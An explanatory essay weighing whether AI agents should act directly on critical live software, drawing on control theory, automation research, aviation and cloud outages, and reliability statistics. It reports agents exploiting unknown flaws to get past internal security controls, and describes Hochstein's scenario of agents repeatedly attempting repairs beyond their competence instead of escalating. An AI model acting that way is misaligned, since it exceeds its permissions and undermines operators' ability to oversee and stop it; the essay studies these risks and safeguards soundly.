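# Putting AI in direct control of critical software: the failure-mode argument and the evidence for and against it

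## Two positions on letting AI act on live systems

When an online service breaks at night, a monitoring program sends an alert to an engineer's phone. The engineer logs in, works out roughly what has gone wrong and changes the running system until it recovers. AI agents can now do the same job. An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps using tools such as a command line or a cloud provider's interface. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all run or sell agents that investigate alerts and carry out repairs. A company running an online service has to decide whether an engineer makes the change or an agent makes it without prior approval.

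The dispute is more about rare faults than routine ones, which even some sceptics expect agents to handle. It matters most for critical systems, whose failure can injure people, permanently destroy data or stop an essential service. The failure-mode argument holds that giving an AI agent direct control of such a system adds failures that are rarer but worse than those it removes. Critics of the argument reply that limiting the agent's actions can keep the damage small, and that human operators fail too.

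### The work of operating software

"Production", or the live system, is the software that real users or physical processes depend on now, as opposed to a test copy. Monitoring programs collect measurements from it, such as the share of requests that fail, and logs, which are text records of what each program did. When a measurement crosses a threshold, the monitoring program alerts ("pages") whoever is on call. Teams also keep runbooks, which are written instructions for handling faults they have seen before.

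The engineer's first job is to stop the harm to users, and a full explanation can wait. Mace (2020), in *Generic mitigations*, defines a mitigation as any action that reduces the impact of a breakage, and argues that teams should shorten the time to mitigation, the time until users stop feeling the fault, before they worry about a perfect repair. The most common mitigation is a rollback, which returns a program to an earlier version known to work. Draining moves users' traffic from a broken site to a healthy one. An engineer can also add machines, or block a single user whose requests keep crashing the service. These actions require only a partial diagnosis, but they do require that. If a new release is causing the errors, draining the region that has it helps for perhaps half an hour, until the next region receives the same release.

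Every such action needs permission, which operators attach to credentials. Security engineers recommend least privilege, which means giving a person or program only the permissions that the task needs. This is meant to reduce the blast radius, the most damage that one action or one set of credentials can do.

This is hard mainly because the builders of a large system can't fully predict its behaviour. Richard Cook, a physician who studied accidents, argued in *How Complex Systems Fail* that such systems always contain several hidden flaws. Each flaw is too small to cause a failure alone, but it is hard to see in advance how they might combine, and the mix changes as people change the system. *STELLA* (2020), an account of a workshop where about 20 experts compared outages at their companies, quotes a related rule known as Woods' theorem: as a system grows more complex, the accuracy of any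 single agent's model of it falls rapidly, whether the agent is a person or a machine. Even the standard remedies are somewhat uncertain because, as Mace observes, a team can't know the knock-on effects of a mitigation until it has used it for real.

One example is an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, that began late on October 19, 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to the automation that maintains the internet addresses of a database service. One program writes plans listing which machines should receive traffic, and three copies of a second program apply them. One copy checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, then stalled. Meanwhile, another copy applied a much newer plan and began deleting old ones. The stalled copy resumed, relied on its outdated check and overwrote the new plan with its old one,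 which the other copy then deleted as obsolete. This left the database service with no addresses. The same inconsistency stopped every copy from applying another plan, so people had to repair it by hand.

They did so in under three hours, but the trouble moved to a system that manages physical servers, which had lost contact with many of them. It tried to reconnect to so many that attempts timed out before they finished and went back into the queue. There was no recovery procedure for this, and engineers tried several remedies before they found that limiting incoming work and restarting selected machines cleared the queue. Later that morning, automatic health checks began taking healthy equipment out of service, and engineers switched off the automation responsible. The whole event lasted about fourteen and a half hours.

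All of the automation in that account was conventional software. A controller here means anything that observes a system and acts to keep it in an acceptable state, and controllers were making unforeseen problems worse before AI agents existed. The case therefore supports the worry about complex controllers in general, but it isn't evidence that replacing a conventional controller, or a tired engineer, with an AI agent makes matters worse.

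### An exchange in August 2026

In *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, published on August 21, 2026, the software engineer Boris Tane argues that an AI agent should be the first to respond to alerts. He observes that many night-time alerts need only someone who can read the measurements and decide that there is no emergency. Until recently, that had to be a person. Because human attention is scarce, teams set alert thresholds high to avoid waking engineers, and so ignored the weak signals that often precede a serious fault. An agent could examine thousands of these small anomalies.

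Tane also argues that diagnosis limits how fast a team can release anything, because agents already write most of the code and systems change constantly, while people still diagnose each failure by hand. Tane proposes software that investigates its own incidents, fixes what it can and pages a person only for something "genuinely novel", with the evidence already assembled. The same software would check each proposed change before release, for instance to see whether it would lock a database table that users are writing to.

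Tane discloses that he is building a company, polylane, on this premise, so he has a commercial interest in the conclusion. His post contains no measurements of how often agents repair incidents or make them worse. His proposal is also less radical than his slogan. The post's diagram allows the agent to repair a fault through automation, but elsewhere Tane says the only valid output of an investigation is a code change, which an engineer approves or rejects. In the starting exercise, the agent has only read access. The team picks its noisiest alert, lets the agent post its diagnosis first, and after two weeks counts how often the engineers concluded anything the agent had not.

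Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software reliability on the blog *Surfing Complexity*, replied the next day in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026). He treats operations as control work because operators take actions to keep a system healthy, which makes an AI agent on call a controller. He then applies Ashby's law, a principle from cybernetics that a controller must grow more complex as the range of states it has to handle grows. An AI agent is complex enough to attempt the general problem of running a software system, but that complexity also makes it hard to reason about. Hochstein connects this to his earlier conjecture that unexpected behaviour in control systems contributes to the worst failures.

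In Hochstein's scenario, some teams adopt Tane's proposal and let agents act on their own. The agents resolve many incidents, but then they face a complex one that they can't resolve. Instead of paging someone, they attempt a repair, which makes things worse, and then they try again. People join only after these failed attempts, either because an agent finally pages them or because they notice that something is very wrong. They must now understand a problem that was already too hard for the agents, the changes the agents have made since, and the agents themselves, which may still be acting. Hochstein imagines engineers fighting the agents for control of the system.

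Tane and an OpenAI conference talk prompted the post. The talk was about security incidents at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which agents used previously unknown software flaws to get past internal security controls in pursuit of their tasks. Hochstein writes that a colleague who did that would seem unreasonable, and that people can usually predict their colleagues. He expects models to become harder to predict as they become more capable, but he doesn't estimate how often his scenario would occur.

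Tane and Hochstein agree more than their titles suggest, since both expect agents to resolve many incidents. They disagree about what an agent will do when it reaches the limit of what it can handle. Tane expects it to page a person, while Hochstein fears it will keep trying. Tane's two-week exercise could hardly settle this, because the noisiest alert is necessarily a familiar one and an agent with read-only access can't make anything worse.

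### The failure-mode argument in five premises

Hochstein wrote a scenario and not a formal argument, but it comes apart into five claims:

1. A large live system sometimes reaches states that nobody foresaw.
2. A controller able to handle such states is itself hard to predict.
3. The controller holds permission to change the live system.
4. When a state lies outside its competence, the controller acts instead of stopping.
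5. People therefore arrive late, to a harder problem than the original one.

The conclusion is that the agent removes many small failures and adds a few large ones. Premise 1 is the least controversial, and the AWS outage illustrates it. Premise 2 applies fully only when the operator wants the agent to handle unforeseen faults as well as familiar ones. Ashby's law links a controller's complexity to the range of states it must handle, so an operator who wants only rollbacks and drains for familiar faults could use a much simpler controller.

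Engineers who favour guards attack premise 3, the permission to act. A guard is conventional software between the agent and the live system that refuses any action breaking fixed rules. In a 2025 position paper, Bloomfield and Rushby make the general case that engineers should aim for "safe use of AI" through the design of the whole system, whereas much current work tries to make the AI itself safe. Google's engineers have built a similar guard, which Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues describe in *AI in SRE* (SRE is site reliability engineering, Google's name for operations work). Before any change is made, this gateway does a trial run, confirms that the change relates to an open incident and checks for conflicting actions. Papapanagiotou and colleagues also want the underlying tools to be unable to take down the live system on their own, whoever calls them. They still accept much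 of the worry about letting agents act, and warn that an agent's mistakes can spread further and much faster than a human operator's.

A rule that blocks harmful actions can also block useful ones, which Ashby's law helps to explain. *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations* (Takayama, 2026) describes tests of the AWS operations agent days after it gained the ability to make changes on August 25. Takayama deleted a firewall rule to make connections to a database fail. The agent investigated and produced a repair plan, but the guard blocked the repair because the necessary action was not on AWS's list of supported operations. In another test, the agent repaired a broken network route once Takayama approved. It is also easier to write fixed rules about actions than about the circumstances in which they are taken. Papapanagiotou and colleagues note that draining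 a site may be low-risk on an ordinary day and high-risk at a regional traffic peak, which is why their gateway also assesses current conditions.

Escalation rules target premise 4, the tendency to act instead of stopping. Tane gives the agent a tool for paging a person. Google's agent hands over to a person when it can't find the cause or when the situation falls outside its safe boundaries. Both rules work only if something recognises the boundary, and an agent with a confident but wrong diagnosis has no reason to page anyone. Google's agent also waits after each repair to see whether the alert clears, and if it doesn't, investigates again and devises a new repair. This is sensible, but Hochstein's scenario would begin the same way. A stronger rule takes the decision away from the agent. Google's gateway can require human approval when its own risk score rises, the design calls for circuit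 breakers against runaway loops, and engineers have an emergency control that pauses every agent at once. The emergency control also weakens premise 5, because engineers don't have to fight agents that are paused.

One can accept the argument's premises and still dispute its conclusion by comparing the agent's errors with human ones. People also misdiagnose faults and try repairs that fail, so the agent's rare disasters have to be weighed against the human ones it prevents. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent saves 30 minutes of downtime in each of 99 incidents and prolongs the hundredth. The 99 savings total 2,970 minutes, so measured by total downtime, the agent does net harm only if it prolongs the last incident by more than 49.5 hours, which is over three times the length of the entire AWS outage.

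This is a serious reply for an ordinary website, but it is much weaker where the loss is a destroyed database or an injured person, because no number of saved minutes makes up for that. The comparison is also hard to make in practice, because a team can measure the 30 minutes saved within weeks but may wait years for enough bad incidents to estimate the losses.

### Three arrangements that the debate confuses

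"Letting AI run the system" can mean at least three things, and the five premises apply to them very unequally.

Under direct control, the agent changes the live system without a person approving the action. Hochstein's scenario assumes this arrangement. Adopting it can be as simple as changing a setting. Microsoft's *Run Modes*, part of the manual for its Azure SRE Agent, describes a Review mode, in which a person approves each change to cloud infrastructure, and an Autonomous mode, in which the agent acts at once and reports afterwards. Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents. New agents start in Review, but their incident response plans default to Autonomous. The manual suggests watching the agent for two to four weeks, then switching to Autonomous for the patterns that the operator always approves. Like Tane's exercise, this builds trust on the common cases.

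A second arrangement puts a guard or a human approver between the agent's proposal and the live system. According to AWS, its Ops Agent (formerly DevOps Agent) specifies the exact operation, its target and how to undo it, and runs nothing until a person approves. Takayama reports from the documentation that the agent refuses to delete databases or storage even when a person has approved the deletion. In one pipeline that AWS published, an alarm starts an investigation, a coding agent writes a fix, and the only human step is approving the fix before deployment.

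Guards and human approval are often used together, but they fail in different ways. A guard enforces its rules at any hour but can't judge a case the rules don't cover. A person can, if they understand the system well enough at that moment, but they may also approve a request without checking it. Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect line-by-line review of machine-written code to decline into rubber-stamping as the volume of code grows, and the same could plausibly happen with frequent approval requests at night. Google's own scale of autonomy levels runs from requiring approval for every action to requiring none, so a single product can move from one arrangement to another over time.

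Under mediated control, AI writes an ordinary program, people check it, and the program controls the live system. *A Soft Landing into the Singularity* (Rivelli, 2025) defends this arrangement. Premise 3 no longer applies to the agent, because the agent has no permission to act on the live system. The program can still be wrong. The AWS address automation was an ordinary program of this type, and it contained a fault that appeared only under an unlikely sequence of delays. But engineers could afterwards trace the failure step by step to a single outdated check, and AWS could disable the program worldwide until it had a fix.

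Evidence about AI-written code, such as how many defects it contains or how often releases must be reversed, bears directly only on mediated control, where people can review and test the code before it runs. An agent in direct control issues commands that take effect immediately on a system that may already be in an unfamiliar state, and each command changes the conditions for the next. If AI-written releases turned out to fail less often than human ones, that would be a good reason to let AI write the next version of the address automation, but it would not settle whether to give an agent the credentials to edit those addresses during an outage.

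## Why an added controller can make rare failures worse

Hochstein's worry about AI agents on call rests on theory much older than language models. Since the 1950s, engineers and social scientists have studied what happens when an automatic controller takes over work from people, first in factories and power stations, then in aircraft and large software systems. They studied conventional machines, so their theories can suggest how an AI agent might fail but not how often.

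### What Ashby's law requires

W. Ross Ashby, a psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics, based his law of requisite variety on a two-player game in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). One player, the disturber, picks a row of a table. The other, the regulator, sees the row and picks a column. The cell where they cross is the outcome. The regulator tries to produce as few different outcomes as possible, because a well-regulated system stays the same despite disturbances.

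To exclude games that are too easy, Ashby assumes that no column contains the same outcome twice, so one response never has the same result against two different disturbances. In a table with c columns, each outcome can therefore cover at most c rows, and covering r rows takes at least r/c different outcomes. Against nine disturbances, a regulator with three responses can't reduce the number of possible outcomes below three, and it needs at least nine responses to force a single outcome.

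If one measures variety as the logarithm of the number of possibilities, the division becomes a subtraction. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a later summary of the principle, writes it with one extra term:

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses) − K

K is the variety that passive buffering absorbs. Ashby contrasts a tortoise, whose shell makes many kinds of blow harmless, with an unarmoured fencer, who has to parry each thrust.

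Both K and the rule about repeated outcomes matter for software operations. Spare machines and backups are buffers, like the shell. A rollback breaks the rule about repeated outcomes, since the same response gives the same good outcome against thousands of different bad releases. Under the law, a varied controller is therefore needed only for the faults that buffers and generic mitigations don't handle. The law also concerns how many responses a controller has, not how predictable they are. A lookup table with a million entries has enormous variety, but an engineer can still check any entry. The claim that a sufficiently varied controller will be hard to predict is plausible for language models, but it needs separate evidence.

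### What automation leaves for people

Unlike Ashby's regulator, real controllers sometimes hand control to a person. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) examined how this affects the person who takes over. Designers who regard operators as unreliable automate whatever they can, which leaves the operators with the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate. These are often the hardest ones.

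Operators lose practice when an automatic controller runs the plant. An experienced operator changes a process with a few well-timed actions, while a novice overshoots and corrects. These skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent a long time watching an automatic plant may perform like a novice. Knowledge of how the plant behaves fades too, because people learn it by acting and seeing the result. Bainbridge notes that manual operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process, whereas someone who takes over suddenly has to act on very little information about the plant's current state.

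Asking people to supervise the automation doesn't solve this. Experiments on vigilance found that even motivated people can't stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. People also can't check a computer's decisions as it makes them if it decides faster than they do and weighs more factors. Automation can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it can't be controlled. For example, an agent that restarts a leaking program every hour might keep the error rate flat while the leak gets worse. Bainbridge concludes that automatic systems should fail obviously, and that the most successful ones may need the most operator training, because operators rarely get to practise.

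She also worried that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations wouldn't have. The same could happen with AI agents. Most engineers who now take over from an agent learned by repairing systems themselves, so good results in the first few years may overstate how well the arrangement will work later.

Bainbridge supports automation in some cases. She recommends automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap. If a process can safely wait several minutes, a person can work out what is wrong. For failures that develop within seconds, she calls for a reliable automatic response. If no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she would not build the process. Her paper is a short argument from studies of operators, and it doesn't measure whether automated plants cause more or less harm overall.

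### Accidents in which no part breaks

In his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow traced accidents to two properties of a system's structure. The first is interactive complexity, which means that parts affect each other in ways that designers didn't plan and operators can't readily see. The second is tight coupling, which means that one event follows another quickly, with little slack in which to intervene. Perrow expected systems with both properties to have serious accidents from time to time however careful their operators were, and he warned that safety devices add interactions of their own. He also saw a dilemma in running these systems, because unforeseen interactions call for people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tight coupling calls for fast, rehearsed responses. Part of the appeal of an AI agent is that it might improvise quickly, but Hochstein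 fears that it might quickly improvise a bad response.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), turned a related idea into a working method. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) explains the method and adapts it to AI. In Leveson's model, a system is safe while it stays within certain constraints, which controllers are meant to enforce. A controller has rules for choosing actions and a "process model", its current picture of the system. Sensors update this picture, and actuators carry out the actions. An accident happens when this loop fails to enforce a constraint, which is possible even if every part works as designed. For example, a thermostat in a cupboard can work correctly and still let the room freeze, because it measures the temperature of the cupboard.

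An analyst using the method first lists the losses to prevent and the dangerous states that could lead to them, then draws all the control loops, including those that run through people and management. The analyst next asks when each control action would be unsafe, considering what would happen if the controller omitted it, took it in the wrong situation, mistimed it, or stopped it too soon or too late. The last step is to look for ways these unsafe actions could come about. Barrett and colleagues supply prompts about AI for each part of a simple loop, but leave systems with several AI agents for later work.

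Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied the method to an AI coding agent at a generic AI company reconstructed from public documents. In one dangerous case, a correct command to stop the agent arrives after the damage is done. This can happen without anyone making a mistake, because the warning may sit in a queue or the approval procedure may be slow. They also found a named authority in the company documents for expanding an agent's deployment, but none for cutting it back.

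A companion method, which examines how ordinary working habits can lead to failures, identified one that develops more slowly. Permission exceptions accumulate, teams delete monitoring rules that never fire, and reviewers have to check more code in the same hours. The same pressures weaken all the safeguards together, so a mistake that gets past one is likely to get past the next. Replacing the model has a more sudden effect, because the agent's behaviour changes immediately while the monitors are still tuned to the old model.

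Carlucci and colleagues used a language model to generate some of these candidate hazards, had no operating data for ranking them, and did not establish that any had occurred. They also assumed that people review most code before it enters the codebase. An on-call agent in direct control would have a shorter control loop, leaving less time for a stop command to arrive.

### Hochstein's conjecture of 2017

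Hochstein came to a similar view by reading incident reports. In *A conjecture on why reliable systems fail* (2017), he proposes that once a system is reliable enough, most of its major incidents will involve either a person's attempt to fix a smaller problem by hand or a subsystem that behaved unexpectedly although its main job was to make the system more reliable.

Hochstein cites three Amazon outages. On February 28, 2017, engineers were investigating why the billing system of S3, Amazon's file storage service, was running slowly, and their intervention led to the outage. On September 20, 2015, the database service DynamoDB failed, as it would again in 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* explains that DynamoDB splits each table into partitions spread over many servers for speed and durability. In the 2015 outage, healthy servers took themselves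 out of service because they followed a protocol that Hochstein presumes was meant to tolerate faults. The outage on October 22, 2012 involved a memory leak in a small program that monitored the health of disk storage servers.

The three outages illustrate the conjecture but barely test it, because they all happened at one company and the person who proposed the conjecture chose them. The conjecture is also as much an argument against human operators as against automation, since its first half describes people making a small problem worse. An AI agent on call would fit both halves, because it is a subsystem meant to improve reliability and it works by intervening in minor incidents.

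### Air France 447

Early on June 1, 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was cruising over the Atlantic with 228 people aboard when its airspeed probes failed, probably because ice crystals had blocked them. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by France's accident investigation authority, the BEA, reconstructs the next four minutes from the flight recorders.

The airspeed shown on the left display fell from about 275 knots to 60. The autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, and the flight control software switched to a mode without its usual protection against a stall, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up. The captain was resting, and the copilot at the controls pulled the nose up to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The aircraft climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet and lost speed. A stall warning then sounded continuously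 for 54 seconds, but neither copilot mentioned it. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, when the aircraft was already falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. None of the three pilots identified the stall, and everyone aboard died.

The original fault was brief. The left display was wrong for 29 seconds and the right one for at most 61. The airline had a procedure for unreliable airspeed, but neither copilot called for it. BEA found that the copilots had no in-flight training at high altitude in that procedure or in flying by hand. The automation flew the aircraft in easy conditions and left the difficult flying to people who had not practised it, which is very close to what Bainbridge described.

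Other automatic functions made the diagnosis harder. When the measured speed dropped below 60 knots, the software treated its readings of the wing's angle as invalid, which silenced the stall warning. When the copilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning returned. The flight director, a display that shows pilots where to point the nose, disappeared and reappeared several times, and at a critical moment it indicated a climb. BEA thinks the copilot probably followed it.

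The autopilot on Air France 447 stopped and handed control to the crew when its inputs became unreliable, as an escalation rule would require of an AI agent. The accident is therefore poor evidence that automated controllers keep operating beyond their competence. But it is evidence against assuming that stopping is safe, because a handover can fail too. The danger depends on how much time people have to respond. Less than a minute after the handover, the crew had taken the aircraft outside the limits within which it could fly, while engineers repairing an online service often have much longer.

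### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than its predecessor and mounted them higher and further forward. In some unusual manoeuvres near a stall, this made the control column feel lighter than US regulations allow. Boeing's remedy included a software function called MCAS, which tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down when the wing's angle to the air was high. According to the US aviation regulator's review, FAA (2022), a false reading from a single sensor could trigger MCAS. It also moved the tail by a fixed amount whatever the tail's current position, and could act again each time the pilots corrected it with their trim switches.

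*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by US accident investigators at the NTSB, describes the two flights that crashed. Lion Air 610 crashed on October 29, 2018, killing all 189 people aboard. During the flight, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew corrected this, and five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again. The crew then extended the flaps, which kept MCAS inactive for almost two minutes until they retracted them. MCAS acted more than 20 times over the next six minutes, until the crew no longer fully countered it.

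On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had faced the same fault. They switched off the electric trim, saw the problem return when they switched it back on, then switched it off again and landed safely with it off. On Ethiopian Airlines 302, on March 10, 2019, the crew also appear to have switched off the electric trim, but by then the tail was pushing the nose down, and they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. Recorder data suggest that they restored electric trim about half a minute before impact. MCAS then activated again, and all 157 people aboard died.

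This is the accident closest to Hochstein's 2026 scenario of people fighting a controller. It also shows why a pause switch for an agent is only a partial answer, because pausing a controller doesn't undo what it has already done. But MCAS was a simple rule, nothing like a language model. It was dangerous because it could act repeatedly on one false reading without an adequate limit, while Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond at once. In the simulator tests behind that assumption, Boeing moved the tail without simulating the failed sensor, so the test pilots didn't face the other alarms that the failure set off. There were also causes other than automation. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) reports that Indonesia's investigators listed nine contributing factors, and the FAA's review describes a replacement sensor that a repair shop had calibrated wrongly.

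The redesign kept MCAS but restricted it. The software now compares both sensors and ignores them if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once per event, and it stops before the tail moves so far that pilots can't control the aircraft with the column. Boeing also added a monitor that shuts down erroneous tail commands from the flight computers. The FAA didn't want safe flight after such a failure to depend on how quickly the crew carried out a procedure, so the new design relied less on people than the original had. This supports using guards to limit a controller, although limiting the movement of one tail surface is far easier than limiting an agent that can type any command.

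### The AWS outage of October 2025

The address automation that failed at AWS existed to make the database service more reliable, as Hochstein's conjecture would predict. AWS ran several copies of the program that applied the address plans, so that the work would continue if one failed. A stalled copy then overwrote a newer plan with an older one, which couldn't have happened with a single copy. Each copy followed its instructions, but the stalled one acted on outdated information about the system, which in Leveson's terms is a faulty process model.

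AWS reports that its engineers had identified the cause 50 minutes into the outage, but before they could repair it, they had to restore some internal tools that had failed along with the database service. The health checks that later removed working equipment also worked as programmed. New servers had entered service before receiving their network settings, so they failed one check and passed the next. These alternating results overloaded the checking system, and the resulting delays triggered an automatic response that removed more capacity. Engineers turned that response off at 9:36 a.m., almost three hours after AWS's monitoring had detected the problem.

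Smaller failures were similar. AWS had designed its customer support site to bypass an account-data system if that system stopped responding. The system kept responding but returned invalid responses, and the site locked out legitimate users. In Redshift, a data analysis service, automation tried to replace servers while new ones couldn't start, and left some customers' databases unusable into the following day.

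Automation therefore started this outage and prolonged it. But the service needs hundreds of thousands of address records, too many to realistically update by hand as machines fail and capacity grows, and AWS calls automation crucial for keeping them current. AWS planned to restore the automation with added protections against incorrect plans, and to limit how much capacity the health checks can remove from one load balancer.

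### The selection problem

These accidents are well documented because they went badly. Authorities do not write long reports when an autopilot flies through the night without incident, or when a health check removes a machine that really is broken. We would also expect automation that works to be involved in major failures.

Suppose a service has 100 faults a year that would each cause an outage. The operator adds automation that prevents 95 of these outages but causes three new ones. All eight remaining outages involve the automation, because it failed to prevent five and caused three. Someone who read only the outage reports would miss that outages had fallen by 92%. The operator needs to compare the total harm with and without automation, which can't be worked out from the share of outages that involve it.

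Hochstein accepts this trade-off. In *Failure As a Means to Build Resilient Software Systems*, an interview with Stiefel, he restates the conjecture and says that pretty much every large Amazon incident he has read about fits it. He compares health checks and monitors to seat belts, airbags and anti-lock brakes, which also add complexity but which he says he is glad to have.

Airbags are a useful counterexample because there are estimates of both the harm and the benefit. An airbag inflates when its sensors detect a crash, without anyone approving it, and the force can kill. The US road safety agency NHTSA estimates that inflating frontal airbags killed about 290 people in low-speed crashes between 1990 and 2008, and that frontal airbags saved about 50,000 lives between 1987 and 2017. The periods differ, but the gap is far too large for that to matter. Studying only the airbag deaths, however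 carefully, would have led to the wrong conclusion. The comparison was possible because millions of cars carried similar devices and the authorities recorded every road death, conditions that don't yet exist for AI agents on live systems.

The selection objection means that even if automation is involved in most major failures, it doesn't follow that automation does net harm. It could still do net harm, because the failures it causes may be more severe than those it prevents. In the example, this happens if each outage automation causes is more than about 32 times as damaging as one it prevents.

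### A break-even calculation

Suppose engineers take 60 minutes on average to end an incident. An AI agent ends 95% of incidents in 10 minutes. It hands over another 4%, which last 70 minutes because the engineers start late. It makes the last 1% worse, and those last H minutes on average. The agent's average is

0.95 × 10 + 0.04 × 70 + 0.01 × H = 9.5 + 2.8 + 0.01H

The average is below 60 minutes as long as H is below 4,770 minutes, or 79.5 hours. If every incident the agent made worse lasted as long as the whole AWS outage of 2025, about 14.5 hours, the average would still be only 21 minutes.

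If the agent instead worsens 3% of incidents and fixes 93%, the break-even point falls to about 1,597 minutes (26.6 hours), and with incidents as long as the AWS outage the average rises to 38 minutes. The agent still does better, but its advantage depends heavily on the percentage of incidents it worsens, which is hard to measure. An agent that worsens 3% of incidents has about a one in twenty chance of worsening none of 100, so a clean record over 100 incidents isn't enough to confidently tell a 1% rate from one close to 3%.

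Irreversible losses should be counted separately from downtime. Air France 447 crashed less than five minutes after its speed readings failed. Suppose a database agent permanently destroys data in one in fifty of the incidents it makes worse. At the 1% rate, that is one permanent loss in 5,000 incidents. If engineers working without the agent cause such a loss once in 20,000 incidents, the agent quadruples permanent losses even while it cuts average downtime by about two-thirds. Removing the agent's permission to delete the data would reduce these losses, as would keeping a backup that its credentials can't reach, but faster repairs would not.

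## What testing and formal proof can establish

Suppose an operator wants to know whether a database agent permanently destroys data once in 5,000 incidents or once in 20,000. The operator can test the agent and count the losses, or try to prove mathematically that some part of the system makes such a loss impossible. Engineers argued about the limits of both methods long before AI agents existed, mostly over software in aircraft and nuclear plants.

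### How much a clean record shows

Let p be the probability that any one action is harmful, and treat the actions as independent trials with the same p. The chance of n harmless actions in a row is then (1 − p)^n. A clean record makes a value of p implausible if that value would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. The borderline value satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, or n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

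For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After n actions, none of them harmful, we can be 95% confident that the rate of harmful actions is below about 3/n.

That statement is weak unless n is large. An agent that has taken 1,000 actions without causing harm could still have a harmful-action rate of 0.3%, or 30 in 10,000. Showing that a database agent destroys data in fewer than one in 20,000 incidents requires 60,000 incidents without data loss.

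For critical equipment on airliners, engineers most often quote a target of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the same formula, demonstrating this would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 342,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a single system meeting this target would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and an airliner has many critical systems.

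In the same year, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, examined a stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this target would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut that to 114 years. They also asked whether engineers could instead fix faults as they found them and extrapolate the improvement. In one program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to under 0.1% as testers removed the first few faults. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear.

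Littlewood and Strigini explain that debugging improves reliability much more slowly over time because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. Each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it helps less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused errors only about once in 5,000 years of running.

They also put the problem in terms of belief. If an observer starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will last another t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). When t equals t₀, this is one half, so after 1,000 hours without failure the observer should give the program an even chance of lasting another 1,000. An observer who started with strong confidence in the program could assign a higher probability, but would need evidence for that confidence. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse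 of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard *IEC 61508* recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, while recognising that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

But many jobs need far fewer than a billion hours of testing. Littlewood and Strigini mention robotic surgery, where human surgeons fail often enough that a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk. If on-call engineers took one harmful action in 1,000, an agent would need about 3,000 harmless actions to show that it was no worse.

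Simulation can supply many more test incidents. Suppose a team wants to show that an agent does harm in fewer than one incident in 100,000, and each simulated incident takes ten minutes. The team needs 300,000 incidents without harm, which 100 copies of the test system could run in about three weeks. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back at their earlier paper and agreed that cheap computing had made it easier to run enough tests. But they warned that the doubt then moves to the test equipment, including its method of deciding which results are correct. Simulation is also limited for an on-call agent because the failure-mode argument concerns states that nobody foresaw, and a team can't deliberately simulate those.

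### When the trials are not alike

The 3/n formula assumes that the trials are independent and that p stays the same. Neither assumption fits an AI agent well.

Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993 that even repairing a program invalidates some of the evidence about it, because a bad repair could reduce its reliability by any amount. Replacing the language model inside an agent is a much bigger change than a typical repair, and the live system keeps changing too. The agent's earlier record is still some evidence if the new model resembles the old one. But Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing measure of how similar two programs are, and without one nobody can say how much of that record applies to the agent with its new model.

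Actions also come in clusters. If an agent took 1,000 actions while handling 20 incidents, the 50 or so actions in each incident probably rested on one diagnosis, and a wrong diagnosis could have spoiled many of them. In the worst case, the operator has only 20 independent trials and can say only that the agent mishandles fewer than about 14% of incidents. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lists estimating such limits from runs that aren't independent as an open problem in assuring AI agents.

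A low average failure rate can hide a high failure rate on unfamiliar incidents, which matter most and are the ones Hochstein and Tane disagree about. If 1% of incidents are unfamiliar, a clean record over 1,000 incidents includes about ten unfamiliar ones, and ten successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26% on incidents of that type.

Adding a second agent to check the first doesn't make the calculation much easier. Butler and Finelli considered three separately written programs that vote on every output. If each fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But when the researchers Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, far more failures coincided than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs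 are harder than others and cause several programs to fail at once. Two agents built on the same language model presumably have even more in common than programs by different teams, so an operator can't multiply their error rates to find how often both will fail.

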